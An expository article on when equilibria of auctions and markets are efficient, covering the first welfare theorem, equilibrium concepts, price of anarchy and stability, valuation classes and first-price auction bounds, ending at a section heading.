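# When Nash equilibria of auctions and markets are efficient: the first welfare theorem for strategic bidders and the price of anarchy

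## The first welfare theorem, Nash equilibrium and the price of anarchy

The first welfare theorem, a central result of economics, is that a market allocates goods efficiently if every buyer and seller treats prices as fixed and prices balance supply and demand. Bidders in an auction can't treat prices as fixed, because they know that their bids set the prices. Game theorists describe such bidders using Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing only their own behaviour. Some Nash equilibria are inefficient. The price of anarchy measures this inefficiency as the ratio of the highest total value that any allocation could reach to the total value in the worst equilibrium.

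Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Price Equilibria in Markets of Discrete Goods*, take one item and two buyers, who value it at 1 and at 2. At a price of 1.50 only the buyer with value 2 wants the item, so supply equals demand. The same is true at any other price between 1 and 2. At 0.50 both buyers would want the item, and at 2.50 neither would. The buyer who values the item more therefore gets it at every market-clearing price, as the first welfare theorem guarantees.

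In the general setting, a seller has m different indivisible items and there are n buyers. Buyer i has a valuation vᵢ, which gives the buyer's value in money for each set of items. Getting nothing is worth zero, and extra items never lower the value, since a buyer can throw them away. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, point out that this set-up makes two more assumptions. Buyers care only about the items they win, not about who gets the rest. Utility is also linear in money, so if buyer i wins the set S and pays p, their utility is vᵢ(S) − p. This quasi-linear utility leaves out budgets and risk aversion.

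Social welfare is the sum of everyone's values for what they end up with, v₁(S₁) + … + vₙ(Sₙ). Payments cancel out. If the buyer with value 2 pays 1.50, the buyer gains 0.50 and the seller gains 1.50. If the price is 1.10, they gain 0.90 and 1.10, so welfare is 2 in both cases. Welfare would be 1 if the item went to the other buyer.

A Walrasian equilibrium consists of a price for each item and an allocation of items to buyers that meet two requirements. At those prices, each buyer's set of items gives them at least as much utility as any other set would. And any unsold item has a price of zero, so the seller has no reason to lower it.

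Equilibrium prices need not be unique, even when the allocation is. Kesselheim (2019), in *Walrasian Equilibria*, gives an example with three buyers who each want just one item. Buyer 1 values item A at 10. Buyer 2 values A at 5 and B at 3. Buyer 3 values B at 2 and C at 1. The best assignment gives A to buyer 1, B to buyer 2 and C to buyer 3, for a total value of 14. Prices of 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C support this assignment. Buyer 2 would get a surplus of 2 from either A or B, and buyer 3 a surplus of 1 from either B or C, so neither wants to switch. Prices of 10, 3 and 1 support the same assignment but give the whole surplus to the seller.

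### The theorem in two forms

In the textbook form of the theorem, people start out with goods, trade them at market prices and then consume. Quint (2014), in *Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs*, sets it out for an economy with many goods, many consumers and firms that the consumers own. Consumers value money only for the goods it buys. In equilibrium each consumer buys the best bundle they can afford, each firm maximises profit, and supply equals demand for every good. The theorem is that every such equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off.

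The theorem needs one assumption about tastes, local non-satiation, which means that for any bundle there is another, as close to it as you like, that the consumer strictly prefers. To prove the theorem, suppose a feasible alternative made one person, Bob, better off and nobody worse off. Bob could not afford his new bundle at the equilibrium prices, or he would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. If it were cheaper, the consumer could have afforded a nearby bundle they strictly preferred, and would not have chosen the old one. This is the only step that uses local non-satiation. Adding up, the alternative costs more than equilibrium consumption. But both come out of the same initial goods plus whatever the firms produce, so some firm could have earned a higher profit, which contradicts profit maximisation.

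Pareto efficiency is a weak requirement. An economy in which one person owns everything is usually Pareto efficient, since any change would hurt the owner. The requirement is much stronger when utility is quasi-linear in money. If an item belongs to a buyer who values it at 1, a buyer who values it at 2 can offer 1.50 for it and both gain. Only an allocation with the highest possible total value leaves no such trade available.

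The version of the theorem for auctions therefore has a stronger conclusion. With indivisible items and quasi-linear buyers, the allocation in any Walrasian equilibrium maximises social welfare. Kesselheim's proof is essentially as follows.

Write p(S) for the total price of the items in S, and P for the total price of all m items. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the equilibrium allocation and let S₁\*, …, Sₙ\* be an allocation with the highest possible welfare. Buyer i could have bought Sᵢ\* at the equilibrium prices but got a best set, Sᵢ, instead. So for each buyer

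vᵢ(Sᵢ) − p(Sᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Sᵢ\*) − p(Sᵢ\*).

Add up these inequalities over all the buyers:

Σ vᵢ(Sᵢ) − Σ p(Sᵢ) ≥ Σ vᵢ(Sᵢ\*) − Σ p(Sᵢ\*).

On the left, Σ p(Sᵢ) equals P, because each sold item counts exactly once and each unsold item has price zero. On the right, Σ p(Sᵢ\*) is at most P, because each item counts at most once and no price is negative. Hence

Σ vᵢ(Sᵢ) − P ≥ Σ vᵢ(Sᵢ\*) − P,

and P drops out. Equilibrium welfare is at least the best possible welfare, so it equals it.

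The theorem holds for any valuations, including those where items are substitutes or are worthless except as a set, as long as an equilibrium exists. It does need unsold items to have a price of zero. If the single item in the opening example had a price of 3, each buyer's best choice would be to buy nothing, and welfare would be 0 instead of 2. The theorem also holds approximately. Roth (2025) proves in *Walrasian Equilibrium* that if each of the n buyers is within ε of their best choice, welfare is within nε of the maximum.

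Prices also give an upper limit on welfare. No allocation can have welfare above the total price P plus the sum of the largest surpluses the buyers could each get at those prices. In the opening example, the price is 1.50 and the largest surpluses are 0.50 and 0, so the limit is 2. Kesselheim notes that this is an instance of duality in linear programming.

The argument is weakest at its first inequality, which values the alternative set Sᵢ\* at the current prices, as though buyer i could switch to it without changing them. Quint calls this price-taking behaviour the key assumption, and interprets it as each person being so small relative to the market that their effect on prices is negligible. With two buyers and one item, each buyer can affect the price. A buyer with value 2 who expects the rival to bid no more than 1 has good reason to bid just over 1 rather than 1.50. If the rival bids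 1.20, perhaps because their value is higher than expected but still below 2, the item goes to the buyer who values it less. The exchange-economy model also doesn't specify how prices are set. An auction does, so one can ask what happens when buyers exploit its pricing rule.

### Equilibrium when bids move prices

An auction is a game in which each player picks a strategy, here a bid or a list of bids, and fixed rules turn all the bids into an allocation and payments. We write b for the list of everyone's bids, b₋ᵢ for everyone's bids except player i's, and uᵢ(b) for player i's utility. Roughgarden (2013), in *Lectures Notes on Algorithmic Game Theory*, orders the standard notions of equilibrium from the strictest to the most permissive.

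In a pure Nash equilibrium, each player makes a single bid, and no player gains by changing only their own bid: uᵢ(b) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ′, b₋ᵢ) for every player i and every other bid bᵢ′. Many games have no pure Nash equilibrium, including rock-paper-scissors, where at least one player would gain by switching whatever moves the two players make.

In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each player draws their bid from a probability distribution, independently of the others, and no player can raise their expected utility by switching. Only switches to a fixed bid need to be checked, because the expected utility of a random bid is an average of the expected utilities of fixed bids. In rock, paper, scissors, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose each move with probability one third. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has a mixed equilibrium. His theorem does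 not cover auctions, because a bid can be any amount and a tiny increase can turn a loss into a win, so the existence of an equilibrium must be proved separately.

A coarse correlated equilibrium drops the requirement that players randomise independently. It is a single probability distribution σ over whole lists of bids, such that

E[uᵢ(b)] ≥ E[uᵢ(bᵢ′, b₋ᵢ)] when b is drawn from σ,

for every player i and every fixed bid bᵢ′. One can picture a mediator who draws a list of bids from σ and tells each player their part. Each player must decide whether to follow the advice before hearing it, knowing only σ. If instead players may decide after hearing their own part, and would still follow it, the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. Roughgarden's example is a traffic light. A driver who sees green knows that the other driver sees red, and given that, going is the best choice.

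Coarse correlated equilibria also arise without a mediator, which matters because a mediator can look contrived in an auction. Suppose the same bidders repeat the same auction many times, each using a learning rule that ensures that, in the long run, no single fixed bid would have done better on average than the bids they actually made. Computer scientists call this property "no regret". The history of play, read as a distribution over lists of bids, then approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Simple learning rules achieve this, whereas finding a mixed Nash equilibrium appears to be computationally hard in general, even with two players. This is a good reason to look beyond Nash equilibria, since a guarantee about them may be of little use if the players cannot find one.

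Every pure Nash equilibrium is a mixed Nash equilibrium, every mixed Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Roughgarden uses one small game to show that each set can be strictly larger than the one before it. In this game, four drivers choose among six parallel roads, and each driver's delay equals the number of drivers on their road.

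- If the drivers take four different roads, that is a pure equilibrium, and each has a delay of 1.
- If each picks a road uniformly at random, that is a mixed equilibrium, with an expected delay of 1.5.
- Now draw at random from all the outcomes in which two drivers share one road and the other two drivers have a road each. The drivers' choices are no longer independent, and this is a correlated equilibrium, again with an expected delay of 1.5.
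- Number the roads 0 to 5 and keep only those outcomes in which the three occupied roads are 0, 2 and 4, or else 1, 3 and 5. A driver who must commit in advance still cannot gain by fixing on one road. But a driver who hears "take road 2" knows that road 3 is empty and would move there, for a delay of 1. So this is a coarse correlated equilibrium and not a correlated one.

All of this assumes complete information, meaning that every player knows everyone's valuation, which is rarely true in real auctions. The usual alternative is the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) defines for a single item. Each player's value is drawn independently from a distribution. All players know all the distributions, but each player sees only their own value. A strategy is a rule that assigns a bid to each value the player might have. The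 rules form an equilibrium if, for every player and every possible value, the bid maximises expected utility given that value, where the expectation is over the other players' values. The randomness comes from what players do not know about each other, even if no player randomises. Complete information is the special case in which each distribution puts all its weight on one value. If players may also randomise, every mixed Nash equilibrium is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of that special case.

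### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Economists had long known that equilibria can be inefficient, but quantifying the worst case is more recent. In *Worst-case equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum as a measure of how much a system loses when its users do not coordinate. They first called it the coordination ratio. The name "price of anarchy" came from a 2001 paper by Papadimitriou and had replaced the original by the time the journal version of *Worst-case Equilibria* appeared in 2009.

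Their model concerns network traffic, not auctions. Several agents each send an amount of traffic over one of a few parallel links, and the social cost is the expected load on the busiest link. With two identical links the price of anarchy is 3/2, and two agents with one unit of traffic each already reach it. If each picks a link by tossing a coin, neither can do better by settling on a particular link, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Half the time they pick the same link and the busiest link carries 2; otherwise it carries 1. The expected load on the busiest link is therefore 1.5, against an optimum of 1.

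For costs, the price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal cost. For welfare, it is optimal welfare divided by welfare in the worst equilibrium. Either way it is at least 1, and 1 means no loss. The figures below follow this convention, with the guaranteed share of the optimum in brackets, so a price of anarchy of 2 (50%) means that equilibrium welfare is at least half the optimum. Some papers on auctions use the inverse, so the bound of about 0.63 that Roughgarden and colleagues report for a single-item auction is 1.58 (63%) here. With incomplete information, the ratio compares expected optimal welfare with expected equilibrium welfare. The price of anarchy of an auction format, as opposed to one particular auction, is the worst ratio over every number of bidders and every set of valuations, or distributions of them, in the class under study.

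The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium instead of the worst. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, motivate it with a designer who can propose a solution to everybody. The best equilibrium is the best proposal that no single participant will want to abandon. The price of anarchy can be much larger than the price of stability. In one of their examples, k users all need to connect the same two points, and they can use a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k, splitting its cost equally among its users. If all of them use the expensive link, each pays 1. Anyone who moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so this is an equilibrium and the price of anarchy is k. Everyone sharing the cheap link is an equilibrium too, so the price of stability is 1.

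The price of anarchy depends on the kind of equilibrium considered. In the example with two agents and two links, it is 1 over pure equilibria and 1.5 over mixed ones. The agents use different links in a pure equilibrium, since an agent who shared a link would move to the empty one, so the load is optimal. In general, allowing more equilibria can raise but never lower the price of anarchy, because the worst case is taken over a larger set, and can lower but never raise the price of stability. A guarantee for all coarse correlated equilibria therefore also covers mixed and pure equilibria, and an inefficient pure equilibrium is a counterexample for every broader concept as well.

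The price of anarchy over pure equilibria is a worst case over the set of those equilibria, so Roughgarden leaves it undefined for games that have none. This often happens in markets for discrete goods. When a seller auctions several items at once and each winner pays their own bid, the pure equilibria match the Walrasian equilibria of the market, so by the first welfare theorem their price of anarchy is 1. Hassidim and colleagues call this result void when the market has no Walrasian equilibrium.

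Kesselheim gives an example with three buyers and three items. Buyer 1 wants items 1 and 2, buyer 2 wants items 1 and 3, and buyer 3 wants items 2 and 3. Each values their pair at 1 and anything short of the pair at 0. By the first welfare theorem, an equilibrium would have to reach the maximum welfare of 1, so some buyer, say buyer 1, must get their pair. Item 3 must then have price zero, because it is either unsold or held by a buyer who values it at 0 on its own. Buyer 2 would therefore want items 1 and 3 unless item 1 cost at least 1, and buyer 3 would want items 2 and 3 unless item 2 cost at least 1. But then buyer 1 would be paying at least 2 for a pair worth 1 and would rather buy nothing, so no prices give an equilibrium.

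Hassidim and colleagues cite a general result that a Walrasian equilibrium exists exactly when splitting items into fractions would not raise the maximum welfare. Here it would, because giving each buyer half of their pair, counted at half its value, brings the total to 1.5.

### Classes of valuations

How much value an equilibrium can lose, and whether a price equilibrium exists, depend mostly on how each buyer values combinations of items. *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices* (2014) lists the standard classes of valuations without complementarities, each containing the one before it: additive, gross substitutes, submodular, XOS, subadditive. Lehmann and colleagues proved that from gross substitutes onwards each class is strictly larger than the one before, and most of the examples below are theirs.

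| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The value of a set is the sum of the values of its items | A lamp worth 5 and a chair worth 10 are worth 15 together |
| Gross substitutes | Raising the price of one item never lowers demand for another | A red shirt and a blue shirt, worth 10 for either one or for both |
| Submodular | An item adds less, or no more, the more you already have | Radio licences for overlapping regions, each worth the number of people it newly reaches |
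| Fractionally subadditive (XOS) | The value is the maximum of several additive valuations | Any one or two of three items are worth 2, all three are worth 3 |
| Subadditive | Two sets together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values | One of three items is worth 2, any two are worth 3, all three are worth 5 |
| Complements | Items are worth more together than separately | A steak and a bottle of wine, worth 10 each alone and 40 together |

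A submodular valuation can fail the gross substitutes property. For example, suppose three items are worth 2, 2 and 4 to a buyer, who values any set at the sum of its items' values, up to a maximum of 4. This valuation is submodular. At prices 0, 1 and 2, the buyer takes the first two items, for a surplus of 3. If the price of the first item rises to 2, the best purchase is the third item alone, for a surplus of 2. The buyer drops the second item even though its price has not changed, which violates gross substitutes.

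In the XOS example the second item adds nothing to the first while the third adds 1, so the valuation is not submodular. It is still a maximum of additive valuations: three that put 2 on a single item and 0 on the rest, and one that puts 1 on each. XOS valuations are useful because one can split the value of any set among its items so that no subset gets a share greater than its own value. The subadditive example has no such split, because any division of 5 among the three items gives some two of them a total of at least 10/3, and any two are worth only 3.

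Subadditive valuations can also have complementarities that appear only once the buyer owns something. In the same example, a buyer who already owns one item gains 1 from a second item but 3 from the other two together. Lehmann and colleagues therefore regard submodularity as the proper meaning of "no complementarities", since submodular valuations are exactly those with no such complementarities, whatever the buyer already owns.

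The existence guarantee for price equilibria covers a smaller class of valuations. Kelso and Crawford proved in 1982 that a Walrasian equilibrium exists whenever all buyers have gross substitutes valuations. Gul and Stacchetti proved a near converse in 1999. If one buyer's valuation is outside this class, it is possible to add buyers who each want only one item so that the market has no Walrasian equilibrium. Lehmann and colleagues showed that with three or more items, gross substitutes valuations have measure zero among all valuations, while submodular valuations have positive measure. Values drawn at random from a continuous distribution would therefore almost never have the gross substitutes property. Hassidim and colleagues give the rarity of price equilibria for discrete goods as their reason for studying mixed Nash equilibria.

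## One item sold by first-price auction

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and the others pay nothing. With one item, any price between the highest and second-highest values clears the market. A market-clearing price therefore always exists, so any loss of welfare must come from how people bid. Whether there is a loss depends on the kind of equilibrium and on what the bidders know about each other.

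### Pure equilibria and ties

Suppose the buyers in the opening example are Alice, who values the item at 1, and Bob, who values it at 2, and each knows the other's value. If Bob wins ties, it is an equilibrium for both to bid 1. Bob wins and gains 1. He would lose the item if he bid less and pay more if he bid more. Alice gains nothing, but to win she would have to pay more than the item is worth to her. Any other common bid between 1 and 2 is an equilibrium for the same reasons, so the equilibrium prices are exactly the market-clearing prices.

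Hassidim and colleagues show that there is no pure equilibrium if Alice wins ties. When the bids differ, the winner can bid slightly less and still win. When both bid the same amount above 1, Alice wins at a loss and would rather bid 0. When both bid the same amount below 2, Bob would rather bid slightly more and win. Every common bid is above 1 or below 2, so no pair of bids is an equilibrium.

The tie-breaking rule stops mattering if we allow approximate equilibria. Suppose Alice bids 1 and Bob bids 1 + ε, for a tiny ε. Bob wins under any tie-breaking rule. He could gain at most ε by lowering his bid, and Alice can't gain at all. This is an ε-equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain more than ε by switching. As ε shrinks to zero, both bids approach 1 and Bob remains the winner. Hassidim and colleagues call such a limit of ε-equilibria a limit equilibrium, and prove that under every tie-breaking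 rule the limit equilibria match the market-clearing prices and allocate efficiently. Requiring bids in whole cents also removes the problem. If Alice bids 1.00 and Bob bids 1.01, that is an exact equilibrium even when Alice wins ties.

The equilibrium at 1 also depends on Alice making a weakly dominated bid, meaning that some other bid is never worse for her and sometimes better. A bid of 1 gains her 0 whether she wins or loses. A bid of 0.90 also gains 0 if Bob bids more than that, but gains 0.10 if he bids less. If we rule out weakly dominated bids, no pure equilibrium is left. Suppose Alice bids less than 1. If Bob bids 1 or more, he should lower his bid towards hers. If he also bids less than 1, whoever is losing should bid just above the winner. The usual defence of the equilibrium is that bids of 0.99, 0.999 and so on are not dominated, and 1 is their limit.

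### Mixed equilibria when values are known

In a mixed Nash equilibrium, the item always goes to a bidder with the highest value, as Christodoulou, Kovács and colleagues (2013) prove in *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions*. Bob therefore never loses to Alice by bidding low in the hope of a bargain, and the price of anarchy is 1.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Alice sometimes wins. She can't lose money on average, so she must sometimes bid 1 or less. Bob could then make an expected profit by bidding 1.50, so his equilibrium profit must be positive.

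Alice's profit must also be positive. If it were zero, no bid below 1 could ever win for her, so Bob would always bid at least 1, and she would win only at a price of exactly 1. Bob could then raise his bids of 1 slightly, win in those cases too, and gain almost 1 each time.

So both make a positive expected profit. A bidder who randomises must earn the same from every range of bids they use, or they would drop the less profitable ones. If Alice's range started below Bob's, her lowest bids would always lose and earn nothing, which contradicts her positive profit. The same goes for Bob, so both ranges start at the same amount, q. Neither bidder can bid exactly q with positive probability. If only one did, that bid would always lose. If both did, they would sometimes tie, and whoever could lose the tie would do better by bidding slightly more. Hence a bid just above q almost never wins and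 earns almost nothing, which contradicts the requirement that it earn the same positive profit as the bidder's other bids.

The result extends to many items sold at the same time if values are additive, because a bidder's profit is then the sum of the profits on the separate items. A bidder may link their random bids across items, for instance by bidding high on everything or low on everything. Drawing the bid on each item independently instead would change nobody's expected profit. The bids on each item therefore form a mixed equilibrium of a one-item auction, so each item goes to someone who values it most.

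### Coordinated bids

*Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) shows that when values are known and a mediator advises the bidders, every correlated equilibrium has the same outcomes as a random choice among pure equilibria, so Bob always wins and pays at least 1. If the price were sometimes below 1, then either Alice or Bob would win at most half of the times when it was near its lowest level. That person could gain by bidding slightly more whenever the mediator told them to bid so low, because they would win all of those times and pay hardly any more.

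In a coarse correlated equilibrium, bidders commit to the advice before hearing it, so this objection doesn't arise and the outcome can be inefficient. Feldman and colleagues give this example, again with values 1 and 2.

| Probability | Alice's bid | Bob's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | just above 0 | 0 | Alice |
| 2% | just above 0.10 | 0.10 | Alice |
| 3% | just below 0.50 | 0.50 | Bob |
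| 11% | just below 0.80 | 0.80 | Bob |
| 19% | just below 0.90 | 0.90 | Bob |
| 63% | just below 1 | 1 | Bob |

Alice's expected profit is 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.038. Her best fixed bid is just above 0.90, which would win 37% of the time at a profit of 0.10, or 0.037 on average. Bob's expected profit is 1.016. If he always bid 1 he would make 1, and with any lower fixed bid he would lose at least 63% of the time. Neither gains by switching to a fixed bid, yet Alice wins 4% of the time and expected welfare is 1.96 instead of 2. The arrangement works like collusion, because Bob occasionally gives up the item and in return often pays less than 1.

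The loss can be much larger. Feldman and colleagues prove that if nobody bids above their own value, welfare in a coarse correlated equilibrium is at least 0.813559… of the optimum, and that this constant is exact. The price of anarchy is therefore 1.23 (81%). To see where the number comes from, scale the higher value to 1 and call the lower one v. Let α and β be the expected profits of the stronger and the weaker bidder, and F(x) the probability that the winning price is at most x. A fixed bid just above x would win with probability at least F(x), so in equilibrium

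F(x)(1 − x) ≤ α and F(x)(v − x) ≤ β.

These inequalities limit how often the price can be low, which gives a lower bound on the expected price. Welfare is the expected price plus the bidders' profits. If no one bids above their value, the stronger bidder can always win by bidding just over v, so α is at least 1 − v. The smallest welfare consistent with these constraints is 0.8136, at v ≈ 0.726 and α ≈ 0.274.

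In the equilibrium that attains it, the two bidders always make the same random bid, and the tie-breaking rule decides who wins at each price. The stronger bidder wins only about 32% of the time but has no reason to deviate, because the price averages about 0.40, while a fixed bid would have to be 0.726 to be sure of winning.

If bidders may bid above their values, the price of anarchy of coarse correlated equilibria rises to 1.58 (63%). Overbidding is weakly dominated, so the lower figure seems more realistic. The seller's revenue can be low even when no welfare is lost. Feldman and colleagues describe such a case, in which two bidders both value the item at 1 and the seller's expected revenue is only 1 − 2/e, or about 0.26.

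### Private values

Suppose two bidders each have a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and each knows only their own. If your rival bids half their value, their bid is uniform between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of b up to 0.5 wins with probability 2b. If your value is v, your expected profit is (v − b) × 2b, which is highest at b = v/2. It is therefore a Bayes-Nash equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their value. Both shade (bid below their value) in the same proportion, so the one with the higher value always wins.

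With n such bidders, each bids (n − 1)/n of their value, which is 90% when there are ten. Roughgarden and colleagues report that the equilibrium is unique and fully efficient whenever all values are drawn independently from the same distribution, uniform or not.

Efficiency fails when the distributions differ. Let the weaker bidder's value v be uniform on [0, 1] and the stronger bidder's value w be uniform on [0, 2]. In equilibrium they bid

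weaker: (4/(3v)) × (1 − √(1 − 3v²/4)),

stronger: (4/(3w)) × (√(1 + 3w²/4) − 1).

Roughgarden and colleagues credit these formulas to a 1961 paper by William Vickrey. But Hoy, Taggart and Wang write in *An Improved Welfare Guarantee for First Price Auctions* (2018) that Vickrey left the case of two different uniform distributions open, and that Kaplan and Zamir solved it in 2012.

All bids lie between 0 and 2/3. The weaker bidder expects stiffer competition, so it shades its bid less than a stronger bidder with the same value would. For example, a weaker bidder with value 0.80 bids 0.465, while a stronger bidder with value 1 bids 0.431. The weaker bidder wins, and welfare is 0.80 instead of 1. The bids tie when 1/v² − 1/w² = 3/4, so a weaker bidder with value 0.80 beats any rival whose value is below about 1.11. Over all possible values, the item goes to the wrong bidder one time in twelve,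 and in each of those cases the weaker bidder wins. Expected welfare is about 1.063 against an optimum of 1.083, a loss of about 2%.

*First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) illustrates that an auction's efficiency can depend on small details of the bidders' values. Suppose one bidder is known to value the item at 2 and the other's value is uniform on [0, 1]. In one efficient equilibrium, the first bidder always bids 1 and wins. If the known value is 1 instead of 2, the first bidder still always has the higher value, but no equilibrium is fully efficient. In the simplest equilibrium, the first bidder picks a random bid between 0.50 and 0.75. A rival with value 0.75 bids 2/3 and wins with probability 3/(2e), about 55%.

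### The worst case

Finding these equilibria usually requires solving a system of differential equations that has no closed-form solution, so researchers have looked for guarantees that hold in every equilibrium. In 2013 Syrgkanis and Tardos used a general method called the smoothness argument to prove that welfare is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimum, which means the price of anarchy is at most 1.58. The worst example anyone knew, found by Hartline, Hoy and Taggart in 2014, had a ratio of only 1.15, or 87% of the optimum.

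Hoy and colleagues narrowed the gap in 2018 by improving the guarantee to 1.35 (74%). Earlier proofs used only the fact that a bidder who wins without having the highest value still values the item at no less than they pay for it. Hoy and colleagues showed that this winner's value must be higher than the payment. If Carol outbids Dan, who values the item more, then Carol prefers her own bid to Dan's lower one, and Dan prefers his to Carol's higher one. Because the two face the same opponents except for each other, these preferences together mean that Carol's value can't be far below Dan's. This step requires independent values, because otherwise the chances of beating the other bidders don't cancel out. With correlated values, 1.58 (63%) is the exact price of anarchy.

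Jin and Lu proved in 2022 that when bidders' values are independent, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium has at least 1 − 1/e² (about 86.5%) of the optimal welfare, for any number of bidders and any value distributions. No better guarantee is possible, so the price of anarchy is about 1.16.

Jin and Lu's proof starts from the bids instead of the values. A bidder with value v chooses b to maximise (v − b)P(b), where P(b) is the probability that everyone else bids less than b. At the best bid, v = b + P(b)/P′(b), so the value behind each bid can be calculated from the distributions of everyone's bids without solving differential equations. They then transform an arbitrary equilibrium step by step, never making it more efficient, until they reach the worst one.

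In the worst case, one strong bidder values the item at 1 and faces a very large number of identical small bidders. Each small bidder almost certainly values the item at 0. The highest value among them is 0 with probability 4/e², about 54%, and otherwise lies somewhere up to 1 − 2/e², about 0.73. Individually they hardly matter, but together they are a serious rival. In equilibrium, their highest bid is at most b with probability (4/e²)/(1 − b), for b between 0 and about 0.46. The strong bidder's expected profit from bidding b is then

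(1 − b) × (4/e²)/(1 − b) = 4/e²,

whatever b is. The strong bidder is therefore willing to randomise, and bids 0 a quarter of the time. As a result, the small bidders win about a third of the time.

Jin and Lu describe the small bidders' behaviour with a number t between 1 and 2, where a small bidder with value 1 − te^(2−2t) bids 1 − t²e^(2−2t). If this bidder wins, the welfare loss is te^(2−2t). The two sides' bid distributions give a probability density of e^(2t−4)(2 − 2/t) for a small bidder winning at t. Multiplying the loss by this density gives (2t − 2)/e², and integrating from 1 to 2 gives an expected welfare loss of 1/e². The example of Hartline and colleagues also had one strong bidder against many small ones, but with slightly different distributions.

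Jin and Lu's worst-case auction also has fully efficient equilibria, so its loss could be avoided by steering bidders towards one of them. Their follow-up paper, *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022), removes these equilibria by making the strong bidder's value 0 with some tiny probability instead of always 1. One effect is that small bidders now risk a loss if they bid above their values, because they may win when the strong bidder drops out. Jin and Lu prove that the changed auction has only one equilibrium, whose welfare is still as close to 1 − 1/e² of the optimum as one likes. The price of stability is therefore also 1.16 (86.5%), so in some auctions there is no better equilibrium to steer bidders towards.

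Jin and Lu show, however, that if bidders can coordinate, a fully efficient correlated equilibrium always exists, even with private values. The price of stability is therefore 1 for both correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. A mediator who picks the equilibrium can avoid any welfare loss, but coarse correlated equilibria in general are guaranteed only 63% of the optimal welfare, a price of anarchy of 1.58.

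With private values too, an auction may have no equilibrium if the tie-breaking rule is unsuitable. Jin and Lu handle this much as Hassidim and colleagues do when values are known. For any δ > 0, they construct bids that are within δ of an equilibrium under every tie-breaking rule at once and achieve at least 1 − 1/e² of the optimal welfare.

The worst case requires a strong bidder who usually has no close rival. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) study how the guarantee improves when there is a close rival, motivated by markets in which AI agents bid to answer a user's prompt. Suppose at least two bidders always value the item at a fraction c or more of the expected highest value. Competition between them keeps the winning bid at or above that floor, so welfare can be lost only from the part of the optimum above it.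 Welfare is then at least 1 − 1/e + c/e of the optimum, even if values are correlated. With c = 0.5 this is 82%.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the competition is unreliable. When two bidders reach a floor of 90% only nine times out of ten, the guarantee falls back to about 63%. With four such bidders it is about 74%, and with sixteen about 84%. Trivedi and colleagues also prove that the guarantee of 1 − 1/e² holds approximately when values are nearly independent, which is useful because values in real markets are seldom exactly independent. In their simulated auctions, which used data on how well different language models answer prompts, the losses were often much smaller than the general bounds allow.

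### Finding the equilibria

*Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms for finding an equilibrium when all values come independently from the same continuous distribution. Economists have had formulas for this case for decades, but these assume that a bid can be any amount. No general formula exists when bids come in fixed steps, such as cents.

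When bids are limited to fixed steps, a strategy is a list of thresholds, the values at which a bidder moves up from one allowed bid to the next. The algorithm starts with a guess of the expected profit of a bidder with the highest possible value, then works downwards, placing each threshold so that the profit stays consistent with the guess. A wrong guess puts the lowest threshold in the wrong place, so the algorithm repeatedly halves the range of possible guesses until the thresholds fit. This gives an equilibrium to very high accuracy in a few rounds.

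These are also the auctions that are fully efficient in theory when bids can be any amount. Much less is known about computing equilibria when values differ in distribution and welfare is at risk. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, prove that with correlated values, and with values and bids in fixed steps, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a pure Bayes-Nash equilibrium exists, so no fast method works in all cases unless P = NP. Other hardness results concern bidders who disagree about the distributions, or unusual tie-breaking rules. It is still not known how hard it is to compute an equilibrium for independent values with different distributions and ordinary ties, the setting of Jin and Lu's theorem. Bidders who can't find an equilibrium may still learn from repeated auctions, but no-regret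 learning leads only to coarse correlated equilibria, for which the guarantee is 63% rather than 86.5%.

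## Many items in simultaneous first-price auctions: why pure equilibria are efficient

A seller with several different items can run a separate first-price auction for each at the same time. Every buyer submits one sealed bid per item, and the highest bidder on each item wins it and pays that bid. This keeps bidding simple, since with ten items a buyer names ten amounts instead of one for each of the 1,023 possible sets. But a bid on one item can't depend on winning another, so a buyer who wants a pair may win only one of the two, and a buyer who wants one item may win two. Even so, when buyers know each other's valuations, every pure equilibrium of this auction is efficient.

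Hassidim and colleagues showed that, for any valuations, prices p and an allocation S₁, …, Sₙ form a Walrasian equilibrium if and only if, under some tie-breaking rule, the auction has a pure Nash equilibrium with winning bids p and the same allocation. Walrasian equilibria maximise welfare, so every pure equilibrium does too, and the price of anarchy of pure equilibria is 1. Hassidim and colleagues call this a "first welfare theorem" for the auction.

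Bikhchandani (1999) had already proved most of this result in *Auctions of heterogeneous objects*. He showed that every allocation in a pure equilibrium is also a Walrasian allocation, and that every strict Walrasian allocation (roughly, one where each buyer's set is their only best choice) arises in a pure equilibrium. Hassidim and colleagues get an exact match between the two kinds of allocation because they let the tie-breaking rule vary.

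### The proof in both directions

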